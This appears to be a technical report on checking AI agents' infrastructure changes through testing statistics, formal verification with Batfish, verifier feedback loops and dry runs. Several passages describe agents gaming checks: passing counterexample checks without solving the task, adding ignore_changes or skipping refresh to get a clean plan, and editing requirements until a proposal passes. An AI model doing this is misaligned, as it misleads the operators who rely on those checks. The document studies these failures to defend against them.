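Showing that the agent fails at most once a year at this pace would take about 55,000 clean runs. One failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to 1.6%, and bringing it back to 1% takes a total of 473 runs with no other failure. Testing alone cannot make an agent safe enough for most production systems, so operators also need checks that catch its wrong proposals before they go live.

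The bound covers only failures that the test can detect. A trial connection gives the same result for versions A and B of the firewall rule, so 300 clean runs of that test would show only that the agent rarely blocks the reporting service.

The runs must also cover the variety of real requests. Suppose an agent always fails on one kind of request, which makes up 10% of the total, and handles the rest correctly. If the operator picks ten requests at random and runs each 30 times, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none are of that kind and all 300 runs succeed. With 300 different requests, the chance of missing the problem is practically zero. Repeats show whether an agent is consistent on a given request, but new requests give a better estimate of how often it will fail in service. The operator can draw these from its records of past changes, replay them on a test network and compare the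 results with the rules that engineers approved.

By this standard, the published samples are small. Incident-Arena runs each model 60 times at each setting, so even a perfect score would only put the failure rate below 4.9%. Those runs cover only 20 tasks. If an agent either always passes or always fails each task, repeating a task adds no information, and the bound rises to 14%. Small differences between agents are also hard to establish. Eight of the models in Incident-Arena scored an average of 4.6 percentage points higher at their highest reasoning setting than at their lowest, with 480 runs at each. The uncertainty ranged from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 13.8, largely because there were so few tasks.

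The bound holds only for requests like those in the test, however many runs there are. An agent that handles 300 firewall requests correctly has not shown how it would renew a certificate. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, diagnosed and repaired 61% of the SREGym problems taken from the two older benchmarks, but only 28% of 13 problems involving new kinds of failure, such as faulty disks.

### New prompts and new model versions

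A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and settings that was tested. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. Developers who called the same models directly saw no decline.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users disagreed with this tradeoff, and the company reversed the change on April 7.

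The second change, on March 26, was meant to save money by deleting old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and trials by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce inside the company. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

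In the third change, on April 16, Anthropic added a two-sentence instruction telling the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, and one of those tests showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

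A drop of that size is easy to miss. A tester would need about 2,900 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77%. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces that number, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. Such a drop is also hard to detect from user complaints. Anthropic says the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and its internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

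Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions. It also plans to have more of its staff use the exact version that customers get. Both measures also apply to an operator's own agent. If the operator tests the agent with one set of instructions and deploys it with another, the 300 clean runs don't measure the deployed agent's reliability.

Some updates come from the provider, which may release a new model or change the product around it, and the requests an agent receives change too. Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026), in *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, advise comparing each release with the previous one, and warn that a version tested on past work may not handle current requests. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests at regular intervals even when nobody has knowingly changed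 anything.

If an engineer keeps adjusting the agent's instructions and rerunning the same 300 test requests until all of them pass, the result gives little evidence of how the agent will handle new requests. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes freezing each new version before drawing fresh test cases for it, then running the old and new versions on the same cases. For abilities that must not decline, Lonkar compares the new version with a fixed earlier version instead of the latest one. Otherwise, ten updates that each lose one percentage point could all pass, leaving the agent ten points worse. Lonkar supports the proposal with a statistical argument but has not tried it on a real agent, and drawing fresh cases for every update would be expensive for an operator who changes the instructions every week.

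## Writing down what must hold, and proving that a change respects it

No check can catch an error that the requirement allows. If an engineer asks only that the reporting service should reach the database, version B of the firewall rule meets the requirement, and neither a test nor a proof will find anything wrong with it. The same limit applies to a verifier, a program that works out whether a configuration has a given property in every case it covers. Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023) write in *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?* that a "verifier cannot prove correctness without a specification", and that specifications are incomplete in practice.

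### What must change and what must not

A fuller requirement for the firewall request has three parts:

```
Must become true   Every address in 10.20.4.0/24 can connect to
                   10.30.1.10 on port 5432, by every path.
Must stay true     Only subnets on the approved list can connect
                   to the orders database.
Must not change    The network handles all other traffic as it
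                   does now.
```

The "must become true" part applies only to this request, and the engineer who writes it also adds 10.20.4.0/24 to the approved list. This part has to list everything the request calls for, because agents sometimes stop before finishing. In early experiments with the network configuration system in *Config But Verify! ReGeNet* (2026), agents often made only part of an update or misread it.

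The "must stay true" part is an invariant, a property that must hold before, during and after every change. The "must not change" part compares the new network with the old one. The two overlap, but each catches errors that the other misses. If someone had already opened the database to a contractor's subnet by mistake, the new network could keep that mistake and still pass the comparison, but it would violate the invariant. A change that accidentally blocked the company's email would fail the comparison, even though it broke no rule about the database.

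*Relational Network Verification* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presents Rela, a tool that compares a network's behaviour before and after a change. An engineer can describe the intended difference and then require "no change" everywhere else. Without this comparison, the engineer would have to list everything that should stay the same. The paper explains why that is impractical on the backbone of a large cloud provider, which has over a thousand routers and about a million classes of traffic that follow distinct paths.

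In their main example, engineers needed four attempts over three weeks to stop traffic between two regions from passing through a third. The first attempt moved nothing. The second moved the traffic, but onto a wrong path, and a typing error also diverted other traffic that should not have moved. While checking 46 groups of altered traffic by hand, the engineers found the diverted traffic, but they didn't notice the wrong path until after a third attempt. When Xu and colleagues replayed the second attempt with a specification of about ten lines, Rela reported both faults at once.

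The provider's technical committee reviewed tens of high-risk changes between June 2023 and January 2024. Rela could express the intended effect on traffic for 97% of them, and 93% needed fewer than ten terms. Half needed only one term, because the engineers expected traffic to stay unchanged. Some of those changes would still have altered traffic in ways that could have caused an outage. Agents often receive requests that should leave traffic unchanged, such as tidying a rule list or renaming a group of addresses, and their requirement is the easiest to write.

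### Fixing the requirement before the agent starts

If the agent writes the requirement along with the rule, one misunderstanding can make both wrong. Suppose the agent has read the old network plan that assigns all of 10.20.0.0/16 to reporting. It then writes version B and a requirement that all of 10.20.0.0/16 should connect. The verifier finds that the two agree and passes the change.

Clarify, a tool Mondal and colleagues built in 2025, runs this risk because a model writes both the new rule and the formal specification that the verifier checks the rule against. As a safeguard, the user compares the specification with the original request, which is easy for a single rule but would be much harder for a change of several hundred lines.

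*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, argues that only the person who wrote the request can judge a submission, and that the software around the agent cannot. Settling the requirement in advance lets a program apply that person's judgement and removes the temptation to adjust the requirement until the proposal passes. Bilal and colleagues recommend making invariants gates that the agent cannot bypass, so the agent should not have permission to edit the file that holds them.

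Requirements sometimes need correcting. In the backbone example, the first attempt produced 17 differences that were either harmless or caused by faults in the simulator, so Xu and colleagues extended the specification to permit them. A person should make such corrections, because an agent can't easily tell a mistaken requirement from an inconvenient one.

### Ambiguous requests

A request is ambiguous if two proposals meet all its requirements but behave differently. Suppose one of the 40 firewalls already has a rule that denies 10.20.4.128/25, the upper half of the reporting subnet, because test machines once used those addresses. The agent could place its permit rule above the old deny rule, which lets all 256 addresses connect, or below it, which lets only 128 connect. If the engineer asked only that the reporting server at 10.20.4.10 be able to connect and that nothing outside the subnet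 can, both placements satisfy the request.

The configuration doesn't record whether the old rule still has a purpose, so even a better model could not work this out. The agent should ask, "Should 10.20.4.200 be able to reach the database?" The fuller requirement above calls for access from all 256 addresses, but the question is still worth asking because the engineer may have written that requirement without knowing about the test machines.

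Clarify finds such questions automatically. A model writes the new rule without deciding where it goes. Conventional code then collects the existing rules that match some of the same traffic, takes the middle one, and computes an example whose outcome depends on whether the new rule sits above or below it. The user picks the outcome they want, which rules out half of the remaining positions. If the new rule overlaps with 100 existing ones, seven questions are enough to place it.

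The prototype implements only part of this algorithm. It chooses only between the top and the bottom of a list, and it inserts rules only into route maps, the ordered lists that decide which routes a router accepts or announces. In a small synthetic test with 14 route maps, it asked the user 17 questions. GPT-4 wrote every rule correctly on the first try, so only the placement of each rule remained to be decided. Placement would often be unclear in real lists. At a large cloud provider, 69 of 237 access lists contained overlapping rules, and 48 of them had more than 20 overlaps.

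A model's uncertainty might also show which part of a request is unclear, an idea that *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026) investigates. The near tie between "4" and "0" in the earlier token-sampling example would be one such signal. Uncertainty would not reveal the problem when the model is confident in one reading but the engineer meant the other.

### Standard network invariants

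Most requirements about where traffic may go are combinations of a few standard properties:

| Invariant | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | All traffic of a given kind from A arrives at B | The reporting service can connect to the database |
| Isolation | No traffic of a given kind from A arrives at B | The guest wireless network cannot connect to the database |
| Waypoint | All traffic from A to B passes through a given device | Traffic from the internet to a web server crosses a firewall |
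| Freedom from loops | No packet circulates among the same devices without arriving | Two routers never send a packet back and forth |

Even these need careful wording. Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*, point out that "set A of hosts should reach set B of hosts" can mean at least four things, depending on whether it refers to all or only some of the hosts in each set.

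When traffic can take several routes, the packets of a connection must also either arrive by every route or be dropped on every route. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, by Fogel, Fung and colleagues, calls this property multipath consistency and gives an example based on a university network. A router splits traffic for a private network between two equally good routes, one of which discards it. Users may not notice, because a retry usually takes the other route and succeeds. The firewall change would cause the same fault if the agent updated only 39 of the 40 firewalls.

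A trial connection tests only one combination of addresses, ports and protocol number. These fields occupy 104 bits, which allow about 2 × 10³¹ combinations, so a verifier works with sets of packets.

### How Batfish checks every possible packet

Batfish is a widely used verifier for networks. It began as a research prototype, and the version that Brown and colleagues describe works in four steps:

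1. **It reads the configuration files.** Each manufacturer has its own configuration language. Batfish translates all the files into one common representation of interfaces, routing settings and access lists.
2. **It computes the routes.** Batfish simulates the messages that routers would exchange until nothing changes any more. The result is a forwarding table for each device, which determines where the device sends packets for each destination. The user also supplies the surrounding conditions, such as which links are down and which routes neighbouring networks announce.
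3. **It follows sets of packets through the network.** Batfish draws a graph with a connection for each hop that a packet could make, and labels each connection with the set of packets that may use it. It starts with all the packets of interest at the source. At each hop it keeps only those in the label, and it continues until the sets stop growing. The set at the destination contains every packet that can arrive there.
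4. **It explains failures.** If the result breaks the requirement, Batfish gives an example packet, called a counterexample, and lists the routes and access rules the packet met on its way. It also shows a similar packet that meets the requirement, because comparing the two often reveals the cause.

Batfish stores each set as a formula over the bits of the packet header. For the source subnet 10.20.4.0/24, the formula fixes the first 24 bits of the source address and leaves the other eight free. The formula for 10.20.0.0/16 is shorter because it fixes only 16 bits, though it covers 256 times as many addresses. Batfish holds these formulas in a binary decision diagram, a data structure that tests one bit after another and merges branches that lead to the same result. The diagram's size therefore depends much more on how complicated the rules are than on how many packets they match. On a laptop,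 Batfish took about five minutes to model a data centre with 2,735 devices and nearly 16 million routes and answer 100 questions about who can reach a given destination.

Each run covers all packets but only one set of surrounding conditions, such as which links are working. If the reporting traffic takes a different path when a link fails, the engineer has to rerun the analysis with that link down. Some other verifiers avoid this by also turning the routing process into a logical formula. Beckett, Gupta and colleagues used one of them, Minesweeper, to check four properties on 152 real networks of a large cloud provider (*A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification*, 2017). They found 120 violations, including some potentially serious security holes.

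### Checking the three firewall rules

To check an access list, the verifier first works out which packets each rule handles. Since the first matching rule applies, these are the packets that fit rule i, written match(i), minus those that fit an earlier rule:

handled(i) = match(i) − (match(1) ∪ … ∪ match(i − 1))

In version A, nothing is subtracted from the permit rule's set, and in version C everything is. The verifier then compares the permitted set with the requirement:

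| Version | Addresses that can connect | Result | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | Passes | None |
| B | 65,536 | Violates isolation | 10.20.5.1 can connect |
| C | 0 | Fails reachability | 10.20.4.1 cannot connect; the first rule drops it |

Version B also fails the "must not change" part, because it changes how the network treats 65,280 addresses. An engineer without an approved list could catch the error with that part alone.

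The result for version A depends on two further checks. The verifier must confirm that traffic gets through by every path, which requires the configurations of all 40 firewalls. It must also confirm that replies from the database can get back. Many firewalls keep a record of each connection they have let through and allow its replies, so Batfish first follows the packets forward, notes which connections the firewalls would record, and then repeats the analysis in the opposite direction.

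"Every packet" is too strict if taken literally, even for version A. Brown and colleagues found that correct networks often failed simple reachability checks because of packets that nobody cares about, such as those with forged source addresses. Batfish now excludes most of these packets by default. That suits reachability checks, but an attacker may use forged addresses to try to break isolation, and Batfish applies different defaults to security questions.

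### Verifiers in a loop with a model

When a proposal fails, the operator can send the verifier's findings back to the agent and let it try again. Mondal and colleagues tried this by hand in 2023, asking GPT-4 to translate a router configuration from Cisco's language into Juniper's. Batfish checked the syntax, another tool called Campion compared the behaviour of the two versions, and a simple script turned each error into a sentence for the model.

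GPT-4 made eight kinds of error and corrected six of them after an automatic message. While fixing errors, it sometimes introduced new ones or brought back ones it had already fixed. The translation passed after about 20 automatic messages and two from a person. In a second task on seven routers, the researchers gave GPT-4 a rule for the whole network and a counterexample packet whenever it failed. It kept switching between wrong strategies. It did much better when the researchers gave each router its own requirement, so that an error message pointed to a particular part of one file.

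*GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025) automates the loop of testing and correcting a configuration. Its system builds the target network in software, applies the proposed configuration and reports what is missing. The agent turns each finding into an instruction for its next attempt, such as attaching a missing interface. After a failure, the system rebuilds the network from scratch so that leftovers from one attempt don't affect the next.

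A loop protects the network only if a failed check can stop the change. The prototype in *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (2025) turns a plain-language request into a structured rule, applies a safety gate, and then translates the rule into firewall commands. Batfish examines the commands but returns only warnings and errors, so only the safety gate can block a rule. An operator using this design would need to make failed Batfish checks block the rule too.

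The strongest evidence on what to tell the model comes from *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026). A model answered questions about what a machine was obliged to do in a given state, and a logic solver checked each answer against the written requirements. After a wrong answer, the model had up to five more tries. Its chance of correcting the error depended on the feedback:

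| Feedback | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 12.1% |
| A message that the answer was rejected | 10.0% |
| The requirements it violated | 59.4% |
| The violated requirements and a counterexample | 97.1% |

Final accuracy ranged from 55.4% with the poorest feedback to 98.5% with the best, which implies that about half of the first answers were right. Whoever wrote version B would therefore find "10.20.5.1 can connect and should not" far more useful than "isolation check failed".

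*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* found much the same with coding agents. Telling the agent once which tests had failed helped as much as about three rounds of insisting that something was wrong, and restarting it without any message did not help. But the repairs also raised the rate at which working things broke by 3 to 9 percentage points, so every repair has to go through all the checks again. The system in *IaC-Guard-V* (2026) applies this rule when it repairs files that define cloud infrastructure. Among other conditions, it accepts a repair only if the security scanner no longer reports the original problem and reports no new ones, and it gives the model two retries.

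Feedback is sometimes no better than starting afresh. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that feedback raised the share of test cases with a verified plan by about 14 percentage points over independent restarts. The paper contrasts this with earlier studies of deterministic tasks, in which asking the model again worked just as well for the same number of calls. Firewall rules are deterministic, so an operator would have to try both.

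An agent can also learn to pass the checks without fully solving the problem. In *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (2026), a model wrote regular expressions (patterns for matching text) for 30 tasks. Its first attempts passed 70.6% of the hidden test cases on average. With counterexamples as feedback, it eventually passed them all, but its average fell to 93.7% on harder test cases. Those checks used a finite list of cases. A firewall verifier that covers all packets leaves no untested cases within its model, so the equivalent risk is that a change breaks a requirement nobody wrote down.

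The requirement itself may be wrong. *FormalFixer* (2026) describes a system that repairs computer chip designs, and lists three possible causes of a failed property: an unclear request, a badly written property or a real defect in the design. The system corrects the properties first, because an agent that works towards a wrong property may damage a correct design. If the engineer had mistyped the approved subnet as 10.20.40.0/24, the verifier would reject version A, and an agent trying to meet the requirement would rewrite version A until it permitted the wrong machines.

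### Access policies in the cloud

Cloud providers use similar methods for their customers' systems. Oracle's Network Path Analyzer, which traces connections through virtual networks, runs on Batfish, according to Brown and colleagues.

Amazon Web Services also analyses access policies, the documents that define who may read or change a resource such as a database backup. Its IAM Access Analyzer translates a policy into a logical formula and uses a solver to check whether anyone outside the customer's account or organisation could gain access. A related check compares an edited policy with a reference policy and fails if the edit permits anything the reference does not. The current version can serve as the reference when an agent is only supposed to reorganise a policy, but if the agent is asked to grant new access, the engineer has to write a reference that sets out the most the new policy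 may allow.

### Machine-checked proofs of code

Batfish checks configuration, but agents also write programs. Proving a program correct requires a formal statement of what it must do for every input and a proof that the code does it. A small program called a proof checker then checks each step of the proof. It accepts or rejects a proof based only on its content, so an operator can let an agent write both the code and the proof. People still have to read the formal statement, because a valid proof of the wrong statement doesn't show that the code does what they intended.

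The closest published work to the firewall example is *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026). Programs that enforce access rules are nearly always written by hand, and mistakes in them become security holes. The paper shows that a limited class of rules, such as comparing a user's role or matching a resource exactly, can run on a type of program that already has a machine-checked proof, so one proof covers every policy in the class. A reference version runs on seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel. It covers the complete access-control list of an open-source firewall, OPNsense 19.1.7, and reaches each decision in microseconds.

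With this design, an agent would edit only the policy, not the code that enforces it. That removes one kind of error, but the proven code would still enforce an overly generous policy.

Chip design already combines models with formal proof in a loop. *FormalFixer* proposes small edits to a design and rechecks the design after each round, until it proves every property or uses up its budget. There is much less evidence from live services. An operator in late 2026 can reasonably ask for a proof of a small component with a stable purpose, such as the code that evaluates access rules. For a script that runs once and calls six outside services, describing how those services behave would probably take longer than writing the script.

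### When the model differs from the network

A proof about a network applies to the verifier's model of it, but real devices can behave differently. Brown and colleagues say that most of Batfish's inaccuracies came from behaviour that manufacturers had not documented, such as what a router does when its configuration refers to an undefined list. They now regularly compare Batfish with real router software. *Metha* (Birkner, Brodmann and colleagues, 2021) automatically tested three well-known verifiers and found new bugs in the models of all three.

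A more basic problem is that the verifier may be unable to parse the configuration. In *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, a paper from Google, Krentsel, Ye and colleagues (2025) report that Batfish failed to parse every one of 1,500 configurations from production routers because they used features it did not support. They also surveyed 30 network engineers, of whom only 30% had tried network verification. Among those who knew the tools, 74% named missing features as a main obstacle. The survey was small and recruited partly through online forums, and Brown and colleagues list many large companies that do use Batfish. Operators can quickly find out whether Batfish can parse their own configurations by running it on them. Any line that the verifier skips should count as a failed check, since that line could affect the result.

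Krentsel and colleagues propose replacing the simulated routers with the manufacturers' own software, which now runs in containers on ordinary servers. Once the emulated routers' forwarding tables stop changing, Batfish's packet analysis can use them. Running the manufacturers' software also exposes faults that a single model of correct behaviour would miss. On their network, a router from one manufacturer once sent an unusual but valid message that crashed another manufacturer's routing software and took down part of the network.

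Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever (2026), in *Self-evolving network verifiers*, object that emulation shows only one outcome at a time, so it cannot cover every link failure. They would rather have agents keep the model up to date. In their prototype, a coding agent extends a verifier while a second agent invents test networks, and every disagreement between the verifier and a trusted reference goes back to the coding agent. With Claude Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5, the coding agent added three routing features for $19 to $42 each. The agents at first ranked some routes in the order the published standard prescribes, but changed this when tests showed the router software used a different order.

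All six finished models agreed with the reference on several hundred tests. In most runs, though, new tests revealed further errors after the model had passed an earlier set, and nobody can tell whether the last set was large enough. Protogeros and colleagues accept that agreement on tests is weaker than a proof, but note that handwritten models come with no proof either.

These defects make a verifier's approval less reliable, but the problems it reports are still useful. Brown and colleagues found that even a flawed model uncovers serious errors. When Batfish reports that 10.20.5.1 can reach the database, the engineer can see why by looking at the rule. If it reports nothing, the engineer has to consider whether the model covers the relevant firewalls.

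The inputs can also be out of date. Brown and colleagues say that most networks undergo changes outside the official process, for example when an engineer logs in to a router and types a command. A change made after the verifier has read the configurations, such as the colleague's broad deny rule in the earlier example, can invalidate the proof. The operator should collect the configurations again just before applying the change, and repeat the proof if anything relevant differs. A proof about the finished configuration also doesn't cover the period when only some firewalls have the new rule, which the rollout has to handle.

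## Dry runs and configuration diffs

A verifier predicts the effect of a change from a model of the network, whereas a dry run uses the software that will make the change. The operator submits the proposed change, and the software reports what it would do without doing it. How much the report covers depends on how much of the process the software runs before it stops.

### Terraform's plan

Terraform keeps a state file, which records the objects it manages and how it last left them. It works through plug-ins called providers, each of which can create and change objects on a particular cloud or service. HashiCorp's *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle* describes what happens to each object when someone runs the plan command:

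1. **Validation.** The provider checks the values in the configuration against its own rules.
2. **Reading.** The provider asks the cloud what the object looks like now, in case somebody has changed it since the last run.
3. **Prediction.** The provider combines the configuration with the current object and predicts the result. It marks as unknown any value that the cloud will choose later, such as the address of a new server.

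Terraform then lists the objects it would create, update, replace or destroy. When someone applies the plan, the provider predicts the changes again, because by then it can fill in the missing values. Terraform reports an error if any value that was known in the plan has changed. A reviewer can therefore rely on the values in the plan, except those marked "(known after apply)". Terraform doesn't report some of these errors for providers built with its original development kit.

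The reading step is only a "best effort". Providers can't read back some values, such as stored passwords, and an old provider doesn't read the settings of features that the cloud has added since. Planning also sends no change requests, so it usually can't show whether the cloud would reject them. An operator can make a plan with read-only credentials, then find that applying it fails because the credentials lack permission or the account has reached a quota.

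### Kubernetes server-side dry run

A Kubernetes dry run goes further, because the server that stores the cluster's configuration handles it almost like a real request. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the server checks the sender's permission, merges the edit with the existing object and fills in default values. It also runs the admission controllers, which are programs that can modify or reject a request, and then returns the object it would have stored. The server refuses the request if one of these controllers might affect another system, such as billing, and isn't marked as safe for dry runs.

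It helps to see the finished object because merges can have surprising results. For example, the order of a list after a merge can be hard to predict (Kubernetes, 2019). Versions A and C of the firewall rule list differ only in the order of their rules.

The server may also drop part of a request. If an agent writes "replica: 5" instead of "replicas: 5", the server by default ignores the unknown field, returns a warning and accepts the rest, so the number of copies doesn't change. The standard command-line tool, kubectl, rejects the request by default, but an agent that calls the server directly has to ask for strict validation.

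A dry run leaves out everything that happens after storage. In a real change, programs called controllers read the stored object and start or stop copies of the service. The Knative project, which makes a system for running applications on Kubernetes, warns that in a dry run the controllers don't act, no software starts and nothing contacts outside systems. A dry run that sets api-gateway to five copies can therefore succeed even if the cluster has room for only three, or if the manifest names a version of the program that doesn't exist. The server also checks objects one at a time. If a proposal creates a namespace (a named section of the cluster) and puts a service in it, the dry run rejects the service, because the namespace was never stored.

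Anyone who sends a dry-run request needs permission to make the real change. This conflicts with the advice that an agent should be able to propose changes but not apply them. An operator can avoid the conflict by having the pipeline do the dry run under its own account and pass the result to the agent.

### Candidate configurations on network devices

Many routers and firewalls keep a candidate configuration, a draft that has no effect until someone commits it. Juniper's *Commit the Configuration* explains that the commit command first checks the draft for syntax errors. If it finds none, the device activates the draft and keeps the old configuration for rollback. An engineer can also run the check without activating the draft.

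All three versions of the firewall rule would pass this check, because the device doesn't test whether the reporting service can reach the database or what else can reach it.

The draft may also contain other people's edits. On a Juniper device, up to 32 users can edit the same draft, and when one of them commits, the device activates everybody's changes. If a colleague has typed a broad deny rule and is still working on the exceptions, the agent's commit will activate the unfinished rule. *NETCONF Protocol* (Enns, 2011), the internet standard for configuring network devices remotely, warns that a partly complete access list could go live this way and leave the device insecure or inaccessible.

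Juniper offers a private mode, in which each user commits only their own edits, and an exclusive mode, in which nobody else can commit. *NETCONF Private Candidates* (Cumming and Wills, 2024) proposes adding private drafts to the NETCONF standard. An agent should use private or exclusive mode, and the reviewer should see the difference between the full draft and the active configuration, not just the line the agent added.

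Juniper devices can also split the commit into preparation and activation. For the firewall request, software could prepare the new list on all 40 devices and activate it only if every preparation succeeds. It would then catch a syntax error on the 23rd firewall before changing any of them.

### Applying the approved plan

Many teams run Terraform's plan command twice. The first run produces a speculative plan, which reviewers approve with the pull request but nobody applies. After the merge, Terraform makes a new plan and applies it. The two plans can differ if somebody has changed the live system, merged another edit or upgraded a provider in the meantime, so HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* advises users to check the final plan before applying it.

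Saving the final plan to a file solves this only if the file that runs is the one the reviewer approved. When someone passes a saved plan to the apply command, Terraform doesn't ask for confirmation, even if the plan deletes resources, because HashiCorp treats passing the file as the approval. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* recommends allowing only one outstanding plan at a time, so that nobody can approve one plan and apply another. A pipeline could also record a cryptographic hash of the approved file and refuse to apply any other file. The agent should have no access to the file, which can contain passwords in plain text.

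Terraform rejects a saved plan as stale if the state file has changed since the plan was saved. According to kansberry's forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, each version of the state file has a serial number, and the number in the plan must match the latest one. This check can reject a plan that is still good. In another thread, *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, a user explains that adding an existing object to the state file makes older plans stale even if nothing in the cloud has changed. The check can also accept an outdated plan, because editing a firewall rule by hand, for instance, doesn't change the state file or its serial number.

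Kubernetes compares the live object instead. Each stored object has a version that changes with every edit. A request can include the version the agent read, and the server rejects the request if the object has changed since. A request can also include a condition, such as "set the number of copies to five if it is now three". The server checks the condition as it makes the change, so no one else can alter the object in between.

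### The AWS outage of October 2025

A gap of this kind caused one of the largest cloud outages of 2025. The software involved was ordinary automation with no language model. It managed the DNS records of DynamoDB, a database service on which many other Amazon Web Services products depend. DNS is the system that translates names into network addresses. One program, the Planner, regularly produced a plan that listed the servers for each DynamoDB address. Three independent copies of a second program, the Enactor, applied the plans. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives this sequence:

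1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor took one of these and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced the newer plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and by now the result was out of date.
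4. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up and deleted plans much older than its own, including the one that had just gone live. DynamoDB's main address in the region now led nowhere.

The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. DynamoDB was disrupted from 11:48 pm Pacific time on October 19 until 2:40 am, and the effects on other services lasted until 2:20 pm. AWS switched off both programs worldwide while it fixed the fault.

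Each update was a single transaction, so no address received half a plan. But the transaction didn't check whether the plan being replaced was newer. If it had, the slow Enactor's update would have failed harmlessly. Agents make this problem more likely because they may read the configuration, work for several minutes and then wait hours for approval. The configuration can change in that time, so the check needs to happen as the change is written.

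### Text diffs and diffs of effects

A text diff lists the lines that an edit adds or removes. An effect diff lists what the system will do differently. In the firewall example, the text diffs are nearly identical:

| Version | Lines added | Source addresses that gain access |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 256 |
| B | 1 | 65,536 |
| C | 1 | None |

A reviewer who sees only the text has to notice "/16" in one case and the line's position in the other. The right-hand column makes both errors obvious.

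A Terraform plan shows a reviewer more than the text diff but less than the effect diff, because it describes objects and their settings. It would list one new rule for each version. It also reveals effects that the text diff hides. HashiCorp points out that editing one object can change others that refer to it. Some one-line edits also force Terraform to destroy an object and create a new one. If an agent reformatted 30 files without changing any setting, the text diff would run to hundreds of lines, but the plan would be empty. Terraform can report an empty plan through its exit code, so a pipeline can automatically reject a tidying change whose plan contains any action.

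To learn what traffic a rule lets through, the operator needs a verifier that compares the network before and after the change. Similarly, the operator needs to know how many rows a database edit alters and which people gain or lose access when an access policy changes.

### How a dry run can mislead

Unknown values can hide the most important part of a change. Suppose the reporting subnet doesn't exist yet and the firewall rule refers to it by name. The plan may then show "(known after apply)" where the source address should be, so the reviewer can't tell version A from version B. Creating the subnet before planning the rule avoids the problem.

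Kubernetes checks its quotas during a dry run but reserves nothing, so two changes can each pass a dry run even if together they would exceed the quota. *KEP-576*, the design proposal for dry runs, notes that the quota controller normally adjusts the remaining allowance with each request, so the developers had to treat dry runs differently.

If the state file is missing, perhaps because the agent is working in a fresh directory, Terraform has no record of the existing infrastructure and plans to create all of it again. Missing read permission can have a similar effect. HashiCorp describes a case in which a provider couldn't read existing objects and Terraform planned to create them a second time. The size of such a plan is the warning sign, since a request to add one firewall rule shouldn't produce 200 new objects. The plan may otherwise look harmless because it contains no deletions.

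Some options also make a plan less complete. With "-refresh=false", Terraform skips the reading step and ignores changes made outside Terraform. With "-target", it considers only the named objects and those they depend on. An agent may choose either option to save time or get past an error, so the pipeline should set the options itself. Settings in the configuration can also hide differences. According to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, ignore_changes can stop Terraform from ever proposing updates to an object. An agent could add this setting to get an empty plan.

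A change's effects on other systems are the hardest to foresee. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) summarises an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025. A change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows. Another program used the query to build a file of rules for detecting bots, and the file became too large for the software that handled customers' traffic. That software crashed, and the outage lasted nearly six hours. A dry run of the permissions change would have listed the new permissions correctly but would not have shown the crash.

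### Infrastructure code that passes its checks and fails to deploy

In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how often valid-looking infrastructure code fails. They gave six models 153 written requests for cloud systems, covering 58 AWS services. The models responded with templates for CloudFormation, Amazon's counterpart to Terraform. The researchers checked each template's format, then checked it against CloudFormation's rules. They deployed the templates that passed both checks to an empty AWS account and deleted everything afterwards.

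Of the templates that passed both checks, 42.7% failed when deployed. A well-formed template can still refer to a machine image that Amazon has withdrawn or a service that isn't available in the chosen region. Depending on the model, 20.8% to 30.2% of templates deployed successfully on the first attempt. The average was 12.8% for the hardest requests, which called for at least 12 objects.

The models did much better when they received the error messages. Claude 3.5, the best of the six, went from 30.2% to 91.6% within ten attempts. It also needed fewer attempts when it could see the whole conversation, because models without that history often brought back errors they had already fixed. When a cloud engineer added hints, every model passed 90% within 25 attempts, but the engineer had the correct templates to work from.

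Successful deployment was weak evidence that a template matched the request. For a sample of 51 requests, a cloud expert listed the objects and settings that a correct answer needed. Only 25.2% of the final templates had everything on the expert's list. Some of the others may have reflected reasonable readings of a vague request, but an operator who stops checking once a template deploys would miss the real mismatches.

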